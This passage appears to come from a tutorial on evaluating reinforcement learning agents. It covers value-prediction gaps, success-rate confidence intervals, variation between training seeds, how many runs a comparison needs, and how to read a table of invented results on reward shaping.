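A gap shows that the predictions are wrong but not why. Predictions can be too high because of hindsight bias, outdated experience, or the upward bias from taking the maximum of several estimates. One way to test for hindsight bias is to retrain with fewer relabelled copies. On the map, the gap falls from 0.30 at k = 8 to 0.225 at k = 4 and 0.15 at k = 2. At k = 1 it disappears because the agent takes the safe route, whose value it predicts correctly. The agent still overestimates the risky action, but a check at the start state misses this because it covers only the action the agent chooses.

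An average can also hide errors that cancel out. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, the value of a state is the chance of succeeding from there. For an agent that always gambles, that chance is 0.5 at S, 1 at M and 0 in the pit. A network that predicted 0.5 everywhere would have a gap of zero at S and an average gap of zero over M and the pit, even though it had not learned to distinguish M from the pit.

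Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this kind of error in language models trained on mathematics problems. The researchers stopped answers partway through, had the model finish each one many times, and counted how often it succeeded. The chance of success often changed sharply within an answer, while the value network's prediction hardly changed. The predictions still distinguished answers that would succeed from answers that would fail, so comparing whole answers would not have revealed the problem.

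They trace part of the cause to the training target. PPO, as they used it, trains the network to predict the final outcome R at every token of an answer. If the predictions are v₁ to v_T, with an average of v̄, the mean squared error for that answer is

(v̄ − R)² + the variance of v₁, …, v_T

so any change in the prediction within an answer adds to the error on that answer. Over many answers, the correct predictions still have the lowest average error, so this pressure matters mainly when training is limited. Training the network at only three well-separated points per answer reduced its errors in tracking these changes by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent notices when things go wrong should therefore check its predictions at several points in an episode.

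### How precise is a success rate?

An agent that succeeds in 15 of 20 test episodes has an observed success rate of 75%, but its true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an observed rate p in n episodes, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
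| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71% to 79% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

The last row shows why the simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unsuitable for sparse outcomes. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that success is impossible. But an agent with a true success rate of 10% has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

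These intervals describe one trained agent and don't show how much the return would change if the agent were trained again with a different seed. In tests of *GzDRL* (2026), a software framework for training simulated robots, five training runs with the same seed produced identical agents, with a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. All the agents faced the same fixed test episodes, so the variation came from training. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on a lucky seed.

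More test episodes can't replace more training runs. If the true success rate varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, the average over N runs with m test episodes each has a standard error of about

√(σ²/N + p(1 − p)/(Nm))

With σ = 5 percentage points and p = 75%, five runs of 100 episodes each give a standard error of 3.0 points. Increasing this to 10,000 episodes per run reduces the standard error only to 2.2 points, while 20 runs of 100 episodes each reduce it to 1.5 points.

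The same applies to language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the training seed as the unit of analysis, because a thousand test questions given to one trained model are repeated measurements of that model.

### How many training runs?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two methods at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 15.7σ²/Δ² runs of each method by the usual formula, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke &amp; Why* applies such a formula to a measured σ of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Few researchers can do that many runs, and a reported gain of 2 points from a handful of runs is weak evidence at this level of variation.

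With very few runs per method, a difference may not reach statistical significance even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used an exact permutation test, which assumes that the choice of reward made no difference. Under this assumption, all 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten are equally likely. The p-value is the share of these divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per method, there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With five runs per method, it is about 0.008.

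Researchers must also allow for the number of comparisons they make. If there are no real differences, nine independent comparisons have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Khabibullaev and Dandekar made nine main comparisons with the larger view and corrected for this.

A narrow interval from a few runs may be luck. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. Tomilin and colleagues settled on ten seeds, which still left an interval of about 30% on the hardest tasks.

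Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that published rankings based on a few training runs can be unreliable. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs, treating each sample as a separate study. The median score over the games varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs, whereas many published studies of this benchmark had used only three or five. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement from the median. For Procgen, another set of games, they calculated how likely each newer algorithm was to beat the older one it was reported to improve on. Several of these probabilities were only 50–70%.

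They recommend bootstrap intervals. A computer draws runs at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average score. The middle 95% of thousands of these averages form the interval. This works well from about ten runs per task, but with three the intervals are too narrow. For example, if three runs all score 100%, every resampled average is also 100%, and the interval has no width. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but suggests checking whether the scores are close enough to normally distributed for the standard t-interval, which needs less data.

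Pairing can make better use of a limited number of runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that researchers usually give each algorithm independent seeds, although they could use the same seeds for both and compare the results pair by pair. If the two scores in a pair each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. Using the same test maps is likely to help, because a hard map is hard for both agents. A shared training seed may help less, since agents trained on different rewards soon have different experiences.

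### When some runs never learn

Averages are especially misleading when training either works or fails completely, as in the MiniGrid runs that never learned. *RLDISCOVER* found this pattern on Mountain Car, where each run with its evolved algorithm either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. Three early runs, two of which failed, averaged −178.6, while ten runs of the same algorithm averaged −144.9. No run had a return near either average, so it is more informative to report that eight of the ten runs solved the task.

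An experiment with few seeds can also miss failed runs. If 30% of runs never learn, the chance of seeing no failures is 34% with three seeds and 3% with ten.

Different summary statistics can favour different methods. Suppose method A reaches a 98% success rate in six of eight runs and never learns in the other two, while method B reaches 90% in all eight. Method A has the higher median success rate, but method B has the higher mean.

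| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.5% | 90% |
| Median | 98% | 90% |
| Interquartile mean | 98% | 90% |
| Chance that a random run beats one of the other method's | 75% | 25% |
| Runs that never learned | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for scores pooled over many tasks, where a few huge game scores can dominate an ordinary mean. It also varies less between samples than the median, which doesn't change even if the scores on nearly half the tasks fall to zero. But the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the scores, which here includes both failures.

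B is the safer choice if there is only time or money for one run. If there is enough of both for three runs, and a test can identify failed ones, a developer can train A three times and keep the best agent, with only a 1.6% chance that all three fail.

A plot with one point per run shows the full distribution of scores, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar included one. When there are many tasks and runs, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a curve that gives the share of runs above each score. For method A, the curve would stay flat at 75% from just above zero to just below 98%, which shows that runs either succeed or fail.

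The area under the learning curve also reflects how quickly an agent learns. For success rates, it is the average success rate over the whole of training. Tomilin and colleagues found that ranking algorithms by a similar area for reward gave a different order from ranking them by final reward. Of the four algorithms they compared this way, P3O had the largest average area, but it also exceeded the safety limit by the most during training, which a table of final scores would not show.

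An area alone doesn't distinguish fast learning from good final behaviour. An agent that gambles on the map throughout training has an area of 0.5, and so does one that fails throughout the first half and takes the safe route throughout the second. Reporting both the final success rate and the number of steps needed to reach, say, 80% success separates final behaviour from learning speed.

### Faster learning, better behaviour or less work?

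Papers often call a method "better" without separating the claims that the agent learns in fewer steps, that it behaves better at the end of training, and that the designer has less work to do. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

Learning speed is easy to confuse with final behaviour because training has to stop somewhere. After a short run, a method that learns quickly will look better than a slower one even if both eventually reach the same level. In the Mountain Car experiments with a flawed potential, the stopping point determined which method performed best. To support a claim about final behaviour, researchers need to train until the learning curves level off, or state that the claim applies only to a fixed training budget.

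Bahrpeyma proposes a list of comparisons for studies of rewards that change during training. If an agent with a changing potential beats one without shaping, the shaping helped, but a fixed potential might have worked just as well. The study would also need to test the best available fixed potential, and the same method with its changes switched off. Researchers who say that a method tolerates bad advice should give it bad advice and measure how much worse it performs. Bahrpeyma also separates naturally sparse tasks from benchmarks whose dense reward the researchers have removed, because those benchmarks may keep a smooth structure that makes a useful potential easy to learn. Bahrpeyma did not check how many published studies follow these proposals.

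A fair comparison of effort must include the work of choosing the reward. One round of Eureka's search for a button-pressing reward trained eight agents for a million steps each. Comparing only the winner with an agent trained for a million steps on the sparse reward would ignore seven eighths of the training. The sparse-reward method should get the same total amount of training, which its designer could use for longer runs or for tuning other settings. Giving every method the same default settings is simple and transparent, but the defaults may suit one reward better than another.

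The time people spend designing rewards also matters when comparing agents. Most papers on methods meant to reduce designers' work report only the agent's performance, but the study in which practitioners adjusted weights for landing a spacecraft measured the time they spent.

Relying on information that the agent won't have later is another drawback. The shortest-path potential in MiniGrid, for example, requires a complete map. This is reasonable if the designer trains the agent in a simulator that already has the map, but a map would be hard to get for a robot learning in unfamiliar buildings.

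### Reading a table of results

Suppose a paper compares four methods on the map with the pit. The task reward is 1 for reaching G, γ is 0.9, and the tests use the greedy policy. The shaped agents trained with a potential of −1 at S and zero at the end of each episode. The bonus agents received an extra 0.3 for reaching M. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Return | Kind of return | Success rate | Runs × test episodes | Steps to 50% success |
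|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.52 | Task return | 75% | 10 × 100 | 400,000 |
| Shaping | 1.56 | Training return | 90% | 10 × 100 | 150,000 |
| Bonus | 0.60 | Training return | 50% | 10 × 100 | 100,000 |
| HER | 0.68 | Predicted value | 55% | 1 × 20 | 120,000 |

With shaping, the task return was 0.56, which is 8% higher than the 0.52 without it. The threefold increase reported in the paper comes from comparing 0.52 with the shaped return of 1.56, which includes 1 added by the potential.

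It also reports that agents trained with the bonus did better than those trained on the sparse reward, with a return of 0.60 against 0.52. A success rate of 50% suggests that all the bonus agents gamble. If so, they collect the bonus half the time, which adds 0.15 to their return. That leaves a task return of 0.45, the lowest that an agent choosing between these two routes can get.

The 0.68 for HER is only a forecast. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 episodes, and if each success took two steps, its average return was about 0.50. The gap of 0.18 is a little under two standard errors, so it suggests overestimation but doesn't establish it. The Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 34% to 74%, just below the sparse reward's average of 75%, but it describes only one trained agent. If half the sparse-reward runs ended in gambling, as that average suggests, a single run with that method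 could easily have done just as badly.

Agents trained with shaping succeeded in 900 of 1,000 test episodes, against 750 for agents trained with the sparse reward. Each greedy agent always takes the same route, so these averages mean that eight of ten shaped agents and five of ten sparse-reward agents learned the safe one, as a plot of the individual runs would show. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large in the number of agents would arise by chance about 35% of the time. The results are therefore only weak evidence that shaping improved the final behaviour, although a test that counted episodes would make the evidence look overwhelming.

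In the speed column, the bonus agents reached 50% success first, but an agent can do that by learning to gamble. A threshold of 80% would show when each method found the safe route, and the bonus agents would never reach it. Shaping seems to have reached 50% sooner than the sparse reward, although the table doesn't show how much the times varied between runs. But if the designer tried eight potentials for 500,000 steps each before choosing this one, the whole process took at least four million steps, ten times as many as the sparse reward needed to reach 50%.

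The best-supported conclusion is that the bonus made the agents worse, though the paper doesn't draw it. All ten agents trained with the bonus gamble, compared with five of the ten trained on the sparse reward (p ≈ 0.03, before correcting for the other comparisons). This is modest evidence on its own, but it fits the earlier calculation that the bonus raises the gamble's training return just above the safe route's.
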